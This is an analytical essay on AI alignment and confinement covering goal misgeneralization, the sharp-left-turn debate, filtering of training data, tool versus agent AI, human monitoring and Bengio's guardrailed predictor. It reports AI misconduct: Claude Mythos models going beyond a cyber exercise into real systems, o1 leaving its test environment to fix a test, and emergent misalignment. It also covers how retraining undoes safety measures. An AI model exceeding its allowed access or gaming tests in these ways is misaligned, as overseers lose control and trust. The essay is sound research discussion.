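Even a system that nobody reverses or copies can cause harm in a new setting, because its skill may carry over without the goal its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score.

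In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin, pursuing the place at the end of the level where the coin used to be.

The reward was correct, since it counted only the coin. But if the coin is always beside the right-hand wall, an agent that aims for the wall scores the same as one that aims for the coin. Even a little variation in the coin's position can help. Suppose the designers move the coin in 20 of 1,000 training levels, and an agent that runs to the wall happens to touch it in eight of those 20. That agent misses 12 coins and collects 98.8% as many as an agent that looks for the coin. This small difference in reward makes training favour aiming for the coin.

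Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less common as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

This remedy requires designers to know what to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it preferred the gem. It had learned the wrong goal if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, but nothing in its training distinguished the two goals.

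*CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that could find the moved coin without receiving any reward in the new levels, but the agent kept learning in those levels before the researchers evaluated it. The method is promising where a system can safely explore a new setting first, but it offers less protection where the first mistake could be serious.

The same problem can affect a goal that seems kind. Suppose a care robot earns reward when the residents of a home are calm. During training, it can calm them only by talking to them, bringing them food and helping with their pain, so calm residents are nearly always well looked after. A robot that learned to look after the residents would therefore behave as well in training as one that learned to keep them calm. If the robots later got control of the medicine cabinet, the one that learned to keep residents calm might sedate everyone, while the other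 would leave the sedatives alone.

If the robot had lost its skills when it got the new equipment, it would probably have been useless but fairly safe. It is dangerous because it can still carry out a plan. Giving an AI a peaceful job doesn't solve this problem, because the goal it learns may be harmless only under the conditions of that job.

### Whether abilities spread further than good conduct

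Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that more capable systems will usually fail in this way. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to end in disaster, that once capabilities start to generalise far, they will generalise further than alignment. A system would then become competent in many new situations without keeping the goals its makers wanted. Soares developed the claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he called the sudden spread of abilities a "sharp left turn".

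The argument depends on a difference in feedback. A system with false beliefs about engineering will build bridges that fall down, and one with false beliefs about medicine will choose treatments that don't work. Such failures expose its mistakes in each new field, and the same general habits of reasoning and planning help it learn. They don't expose a wrong goal, because a system that wants to impress its makers will build a bridge that stands up just as well as one built by a system that wants people to cross safely.

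They also compare training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and this produced brains that could do much more than survive on the savannah. People used those brains to go to the Moon, but they didn't come to want as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. Their abilities extended far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, but their behaviour no longer matched what selection had favoured.

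Quintin Pope disputes this comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Evolution shaped the human brain's general design but couldn't directly shape what each person learned in a lifetime. He attributes the sudden growth of human abilities largely to culture, which let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. AI developers train a system's behaviour directly and can correct it as they go. He concludes that human evolution is a poor guide to how far an AI's conduct will follow its training.

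In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), Millidge argued the opposite of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. He thinks it is usually easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, just as most people can recognise a good meal they couldn't cook. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from the text they are first trained on. A model may therefore know what people would want in a new field before it can do much there.

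Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that a capable system will understand human values, because understanding is itself an ability. Their concern is whether the system will act on those values. The care robot might know that the residents wouldn't want sedatives and still give them. But Millidge's argument makes alignment look easier than it would if developers had to teach every value from scratch, since training only needs to connect a model's behaviour to values it has already learned.

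#### What results from 2025 and 2026 add

The security incidents involving Claude Mythos 5 are some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It could apply its skill to real systems, but it did not act with the restraint they called for.

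The four earlier incidents are harder to interpret because, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains, the instructions wrongly described the setting as a simulation. In an actual simulation, attacking every reachable machine harms nobody. The models' conduct suited the setting they had been told about, much as the CoinRun agent's route suited the levels it had trained on. But a person given false instructions could also have made mistakes, so these incidents are weaker evidence that the models' goals were at fault.

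The comparison is rough, but Anthropic's later tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 showed a similar gap between subjects. The model's good behaviour in programming did not guarantee good behaviour in security, even though Anthropic says that skill in one led to skill in the other.

Soares also distrusts good results on alignment tests. Anthropic had called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos*, Soares replied that the company had only "superficially" trained away warning signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions. If he is right, a model could score well on the tests without having better goals. But his view is also harder to test, since he could interpret almost any improvement in behaviour as superficial.

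Other results show that training can change a model's conduct well beyond the situations it covers. One example is emergent misalignment, in which bad conduct spreads. Good conduct also spread when Anthropic trained Claude on advice about ethical dilemmas, though the test scenarios didn't require abilities far beyond those the model already had.

In He and colleagues' experiment with hidden-role games, the habit of telling partial lies spread further than the skill of winning by deception. In Liu and Xie's game experiments, abilities sometimes spread weakly, especially in models already trained on reasoning. Yudkowsky's claim applies once abilities generalise far, so small models with weak transfer can't refute it or provide much support for it.

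It is hard to say whether a model's abilities or its alignment has generalised further, because the two have no common scale. A model might solve 60% of problems in a new domain and behave properly in 95% of cases. That doesn't mean its alignment has generalised better, since misbehaving in 5% of cases could still be unacceptable, even though it fails at problems much more often.

Risk can also grow when a model's conduct stays the same. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 5% of its runs, or 50 times in 1,000 runs. If 2% of those attempts succeed, it causes harm once. If general training raises the success rate to 60%, it causes harm 30 times. To keep the number at one, the developer would have to reduce harmful attempts to about 0.17% of runs. So when a model gains abilities in unexpected domains, its conduct there has to improve to keep the risk from growing, even if Yudkowsky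 and Soares are wrong about whether abilities or conduct generalise further.

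## Confining a system to its domain, and what that costs

If a system's abilities spread to new areas and its good conduct may not, a developer can limit what the system is able to do instead of relying on its goals. The developer can limit the answers the system gives, the subjects it learns about, the jobs it takes on, or the actions it takes without permission. These limits fail in different ways, and each removes something that customers or developers value.

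### Restricting the output

AlphaFold and AlphaProof are examples of the tightest kind of confinement. AlphaFold can return only the positions of atoms, and AlphaProof only proof steps. Neither can send an email or order chemicals, whatever goals its training has produced. The software around the network enforces this restriction, so it works even if nobody understands the network.

The restriction weakens as the range of permitted answers grows. A list of atom positions can describe a poison as well as a medicine. Text can contain a working computer program, a false accusation or a plan for a robbery, so a system that can only write text is hardly confined.

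People also act on the answers. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term "tool AI" around 2011, wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps. In his account, tools and agents both work out the best action, but a tool explains it to a person while an agent carries it out. The writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that drivers follow the directions, so a navigation app changes the traffic even though it doesn't control any traffic lights.

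Branwen mentions Braess's paradox, in which individually sensible routes slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. If the drivers split evenly, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a shortcut opens that lets drivers take both narrow roads. An app that gives each driver the fastest route will end up sending everyone that way, and the trip will take 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. The app's answers are still correct for each driver, because switching back to a wide road would make the trip 85 minutes.

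A planning tool may also recommend a larger role for itself. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that must find the best plan using only its controller's resources. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most capable, so the best plan may be to let the tool act.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Developers can also keep a system from learning a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of the models they filtered the text to remove this biology.

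The filter searched for terms such as "pathogen". Its strong version removed the 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training that contained at least two of these terms. For one model, the researchers used a weaker version in the final stage, where a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept nearly half. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The table gives scores from the page for the unfiltered model,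 EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that ran the project with the UK AI Security Institute.

| Model | Biology, choices shown together | Biology, choices rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
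| No filter, circuit breaking added | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Strong filter, then weaker filter, circuit breaking added | 30.0% | 23.9% | 58.0% |

If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. The strong filter cuts k from 24% to 14% on the first test and from 15% to zero on the second. Some of the remaining 14% on the first test may therefore reflect skill at comparing answers rather than knowledge of biology. The general scores hardly changed, although the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that includes some biology.

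Developers apply circuit breaking after training to scramble a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. The version in the table also trains the model to withstand interference with that activity. It scored at least as well as filtering but was much easier to undo.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred training steps. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the missing biology for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and the models still resisted relearning it. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The methods differ because a model that has learned to refuse still has the knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* points out in a summary of the study that a model can't offer much help with bomb-making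 if it never learned about it, even if it answers willingly.

This protection is limited because the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could continue. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise.

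An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The researchers wrote 1,000 more questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about biology. Models with circuit breaking resisted this attack, but no combination of defences withstood retraining followed by the same test. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, though a person could use the search tool too. A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by giving the missing documents only to users it trusts.

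#### Facts, skills and conduct

Filtering training data works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't need precise knowledge. If they are right, removing text about war from a model's training data could make it bad at advising on weapons without making it more peaceful.

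Dangerous skills may also be harder to filter out of training data than dangerous facts. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general progress in programming, a filter would have to remove ordinary code to prevent it. Knowledge of people would be even harder to remove, because people appear in almost every kind of text. A developer who wanted to build Hubinger's STEM AI would therefore have to select suitable texts to train on instead of filtering a general dataset.

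The study used small models that hadn't been trained as assistants, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. A stronger attack might recover more than the researchers' did. The researchers tried replacing the missing facts with false ones, but this often raised the biology scores, possibly because the false documents still taught the models how to approach the questions. Several large companies have said they filter their training data for safety. When the study appeared, none had published what it removed or measured the effect precisely, so outsiders couldn't tell how well the method worked on the strongest models.

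### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do bounded tasks but may know a great deal. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services when people needed them. Together they could do everything people expect of a general AI, without a single agent pursuing one goal across all those tasks.

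Drexler uses translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and stay safe. To translate "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big" into French, a translator has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase, because the word for "big" takes a different form for each. That requires knowing something about trophies and suitcases, and a superb translator would also need to know about law, medicine and jealousy. Drexler argues that limiting a system's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge of the world. This is almost the opposite of Kumar and Garrabrant's approach, which limits a system's knowledge of people.

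How safe such a translator would be depends on its reward. If training rewards it for matching the work of good translators on a fixed set of texts, it can't increase its reward by influencing anyone. If its reward comes from readers' ratings, it could increase that reward by making a translation more pleasing than the original.

Combining services can also recreate the agent that Drexler wants to avoid. Suppose one service writes plans, another writes programs and a third rents computers. If a simple program passes each plan to the other two, the combination can acquire computers to finish a job, which none of the services could do alone. Drexler accepts that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that he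 assumes concerns about agents are important.

The industry has also developed differently from how he pictured it. The same general-purpose model now translates, writes programs and works as an agent. A company can still put this model behind a web page that only translates, but then the confinement depends on the web page, because the model still has its other skills.

### Limiting what a general system may do

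When a system is general, developers can still limit its autonomy, meaning what it can do without a person's agreement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans to do this. The company would first try to train a model to have good goals. In case that fails, it would also treat the model as an untrusted insider, an idea borrowed from computer security, by giving it access only to certain systems and monitoring what it does there.

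Shah and colleagues would also restrict dangerous abilities to approved users and purposes. They think removing such abilities entirely would be ideal, but wrote in April 2025 that this was still technically elusive and might damage too many useful applications. The filtering study, published four months later, weakens the technical objection for factual knowledge, at least in small models.

Bounded autonomy takes up people's time. Suppose an assistant takes 1,000 steps a day, ten of which could do serious harm, and a person needs 30 seconds to check a step. Checking every step takes more than eight hours. If a monitor picks out 20 steps, including nine of the ten dangerous ones, checking takes ten minutes, but one dangerous step goes ahead unchecked. A company that wants its assistant to be both fast and safe needs a better monitor. Shah and colleagues expect oversight to become harder as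 models become more capable than the people who supervise them, so they plan to use AI for much of that oversight.

The limits must also exist in practice. The models in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents were cut off from the internet only on paper.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to avoid creating an agent at all. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and predict what will happen, without acting to bring anything about. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design and offers a mathematical argument for its safety.

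The system's training data separates facts from claims. A measurement can count as a fact, but most text becomes a record that a particular person said something. An ordinary language model trained on the sentence "I must not let them switch me off" learns to produce sentences like it, whereas the predictor learns that someone wrote the sentence and has to explain why. The predictor also has to estimate separately whether each claim is true, so that it doesn't just learn to repeat what people say.

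The predictor answers a question with a probability. It is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from some starting assumptions and all the evidence in the data. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses a prediction, so it doesn't have the incentive that led the news recommender to change its readers' opinions. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training doesn't favour answers with particular effects.

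A separate program, the guardrail, releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is not. It then compares the two in log-odds, where a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

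Small risks can still add up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of harm by only 0.1 and the effects add. The guardrail would release every answer, and 50 answers would raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also limit the total risk from using the system, and assume that a perfectly accurate predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit.

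#### The bound and its main assumption

The theorem covers predictors that fall short of perfect accuracy. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of the specified harm above the total limit. They then sort all possible predictors into bands by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the target. Their result is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

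R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band.

In the proof, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is the chance that training ends in each band times the share of dangerous predictors there, summed over all the bands. That share is never more than C × R, and the chances add up to 1, so the total can't be more than C × R either.

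If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common within a band, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

The proof depends on the assumption about C. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training doesn't reward predictors for being dangerous. But training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if the errors that make them dangerous are easy to learn. That may have happened in the emergent misalignment experiments, where a broad bad rule was easier to learn than a narrow one. Those models learned from bad answers, so the result doesn't apply directly here, but it shows that training can favour behaviour that nobody rewarded separately.

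The bound is useful only if R is small too. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. Harming 100 users might require the predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single false assumption, such as that slow emotional pressure is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band made that assumption, R would be at least 1%.

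Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real system. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is tiny by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim. Almost no untrained network predicts well, so randomly sampled networks would rarely fall in the low-loss bands where training is supposed to end.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler argument that doesn't need the assumption about C. If training brings the predictor close enough to the target, and the target is safe with the guardrail in place, the finished system will be safe too. The argument doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor partway through training.

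The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, or groups of predictors that interact. The design lacks a finished method for separating facts from claims. Other people could still build an agent that uses the predictor to choose its actions, which is a likely use for a machine that accurately forecasts what each action will do.

### Why tools become agents

Branwen gives two reasons to expect that pressure. One is that people slow things down. Suppose a trading program takes a second to pick a trade and a person takes another second to approve it. Even if the program picked trades instantly, the two together would be only twice as fast as before, while a rival that removed the person would not have this limit.

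People may also stop adding much to the decision. In "advanced chess", where people partnered with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program proposed moves and the person chose among them. Branwen reports that from around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including slips of the mouse. An overseer who accepts nearly every suggestion can also lose the skill needed to spot a bad one.

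He also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about each question. He adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool and will often do better.

This argument groups together choices with very different risks. Choosing which part of an image to examine happens inside a computation, while choosing to email a supplier affects the world. AlphaProof explores many possible proofs and spends more effort on the promising ones, but it can output only proof steps. A developer can therefore keep a system confined and still get some of the benefits Branwen describes, though not those that come from acting in the world, such as running experiments without waiting for a person.

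Branwen's economic argument has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies are deliberately making AI more agent-like because their users want it. It also predicts that training for effectiveness will produce more driven systems whether or not companies intend it, and cites OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to fix a broken test. Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5, which lacked the early lessons in stopping, illustrates the commercial pressure.

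Drexler disagrees about how far this will go, arguing that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Speed matters greatly in tactical decisions, such as individual trades, but much less in decisions about what a company should do over several years. If a board spends a week considering a three-year plan, the delay is less than 1% of the plan's length. AI services could give the board several options with their costs and risks, and the board would still choose among them.

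Drexler's distinction is sensible, but it leaves a lot of dangerous work to machines. Cyberattacks and the defences against them both consist of many fast tactical decisions. The board might also choose among options that all came from the same system, which would give that system considerable influence over the strategy.

### What a confined system can't prevent

Yudkowsky makes a different objection in *AGI Ruin*. A developer could build a system that is safe because it is weak, but another developer would later be able to build a stronger one, and would do so. He therefore thinks the first careful developer would need an AI that could stop everyone else. His deliberately extreme example is an AI that destroys the world's graphics chips, which are used to train most AI systems. He argues that nobody has found an action that a safely weak AI could carry out and that would prevent others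 from building a dangerous one.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of building a catastrophic system. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one developer confines its systems so well that its own risk falls to zero, the total risk from the other nine is still about 37%.

This is a strong objection to confinement as a complete plan, but not to confining any particular system. The developer in the example has still removed its own share of the danger. Governments could also stop the other developers by law, without using a powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves now call for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

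Drexler offers another way to protect people from dangerous agents. In his model, such an agent would appear in a world that already had very capable services, some of which could find and repair software flaws, watch for unusual uses of computing power, or check other systems' plans. These services would help most where defence is about as easy as attack, and much less against a new disease that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine.

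Specialised systems also have to be good enough for people to prefer them to general-purpose ones. AlphaFold became valuable because it predicted protein structures extremely well, and biologists didn't need it to do anything else. Many other jobs are harder to separate from the work around them. An AI assistant for doctors that can interpret scans, but can't deal with patients' worries, hospital rules or recent letters, may lose customers to a general-purpose model that handles all of these.

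### Microsoft's plan and Aguirre's

Microsoft has said it will try to build powerful AI within such limits. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to work on "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that would far exceed people in particular domains but would not have unlimited autonomy. His examples were medical diagnosis, clean energy and a personal AI companion.

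Medical diagnosis is the clearest of these, since Microsoft had reported results on it a few months earlier. Its diagnostic system solved about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for a group of doctors, who had to work without books or colleagues. But the system got its best results by coordinating a general-purpose OpenAI model, so its narrow job relied on broad knowledge and skill. A personal companion's job is hardly narrow, and it would need a detailed model of humans.

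Suleyman's announcement stated an intention but gave no measurable limit on generality or autonomy that outsiders could use to check whether Microsoft was keeping to the plan. Microsoft also sells general-purpose assistants, so the plan describes only part of its business.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and he wants governments to set the limits. In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes forgoing systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems with one or two of these properties. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent in its domain but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but can't do much besides drive.

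His proposal includes a legal cap on the computing used to train and run the largest models, and strict liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties. Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for the harm its system caused even if it had been careful. This changes the competition Branwen describes, because a company that removed human oversight would gain speed but have to pay for accidents.

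No major government has adopted these limits, and the leading developers have moved in the opposite direction. Claude Mythos 5, for example, can work in many domains, act for long periods without help and outperform most people at some difficult tasks. In October 2025, Aguirre's institute organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Many prominent people signed the statement, but it is not binding.

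### Where narrow AI ends

Any law of this kind has to define what it forbids, which Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 would be prohibitively difficult. They thought the difference between narrow and general AI was real, but they had no rigorous way to classify systems partway between the two. They asked at what level of intelligence a government would ban a search engine that understands ordinary language, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. A workshop of about a dozen experts had recently tried to devise tests of progress towards general AI and reached no definitive conclusions.

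They also doubted that anyone would enforce such a ban. Trading firms and armies wouldn't give up useful software just because it might be a step towards general AI, and other countries would speed up if one country slowed down. They thought an unsuccessful ban could be worse than none, since it might move the work to countries that cared less about safety.

Later definitions answer part of the objection. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Official guidance from 2025 adds a rough test based on how much computing went into training the model and whether it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose, however much computing went into training it. Regulators can apply this test to existing models, which is more than Goertzel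 and Pitt thought possible.

But the rule doesn't identify steps towards general AI. A better method for training chess programs may later improve general-purpose models, as methods from other games have done. DeepMind's definition has the same limitation. Shah and colleagues plan for AGI that matches or exceeds the best 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A law that applied only at that level would not cover the systems that came just before it.

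Aguirre's three properties are more useful for this purpose because a regulator could track increases in each. They are still matters of degree, and autonomy can increase suddenly. A general-purpose model that answers questions becomes much more autonomous when someone connects it to a computer's command line, even though its weights stay the same. A rule about autonomy therefore has to cover the whole system people use, including its tools and permissions.

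A developer can confine its own system without settling what counts as narrow. It can list the outputs, tools and data the job requires, remove the rest, and test whether the system can get around the restrictions. Goertzel and Pitt's house-cleaning robot, for example, might have no internet connection and no ability to make purchases or unlock the front door.
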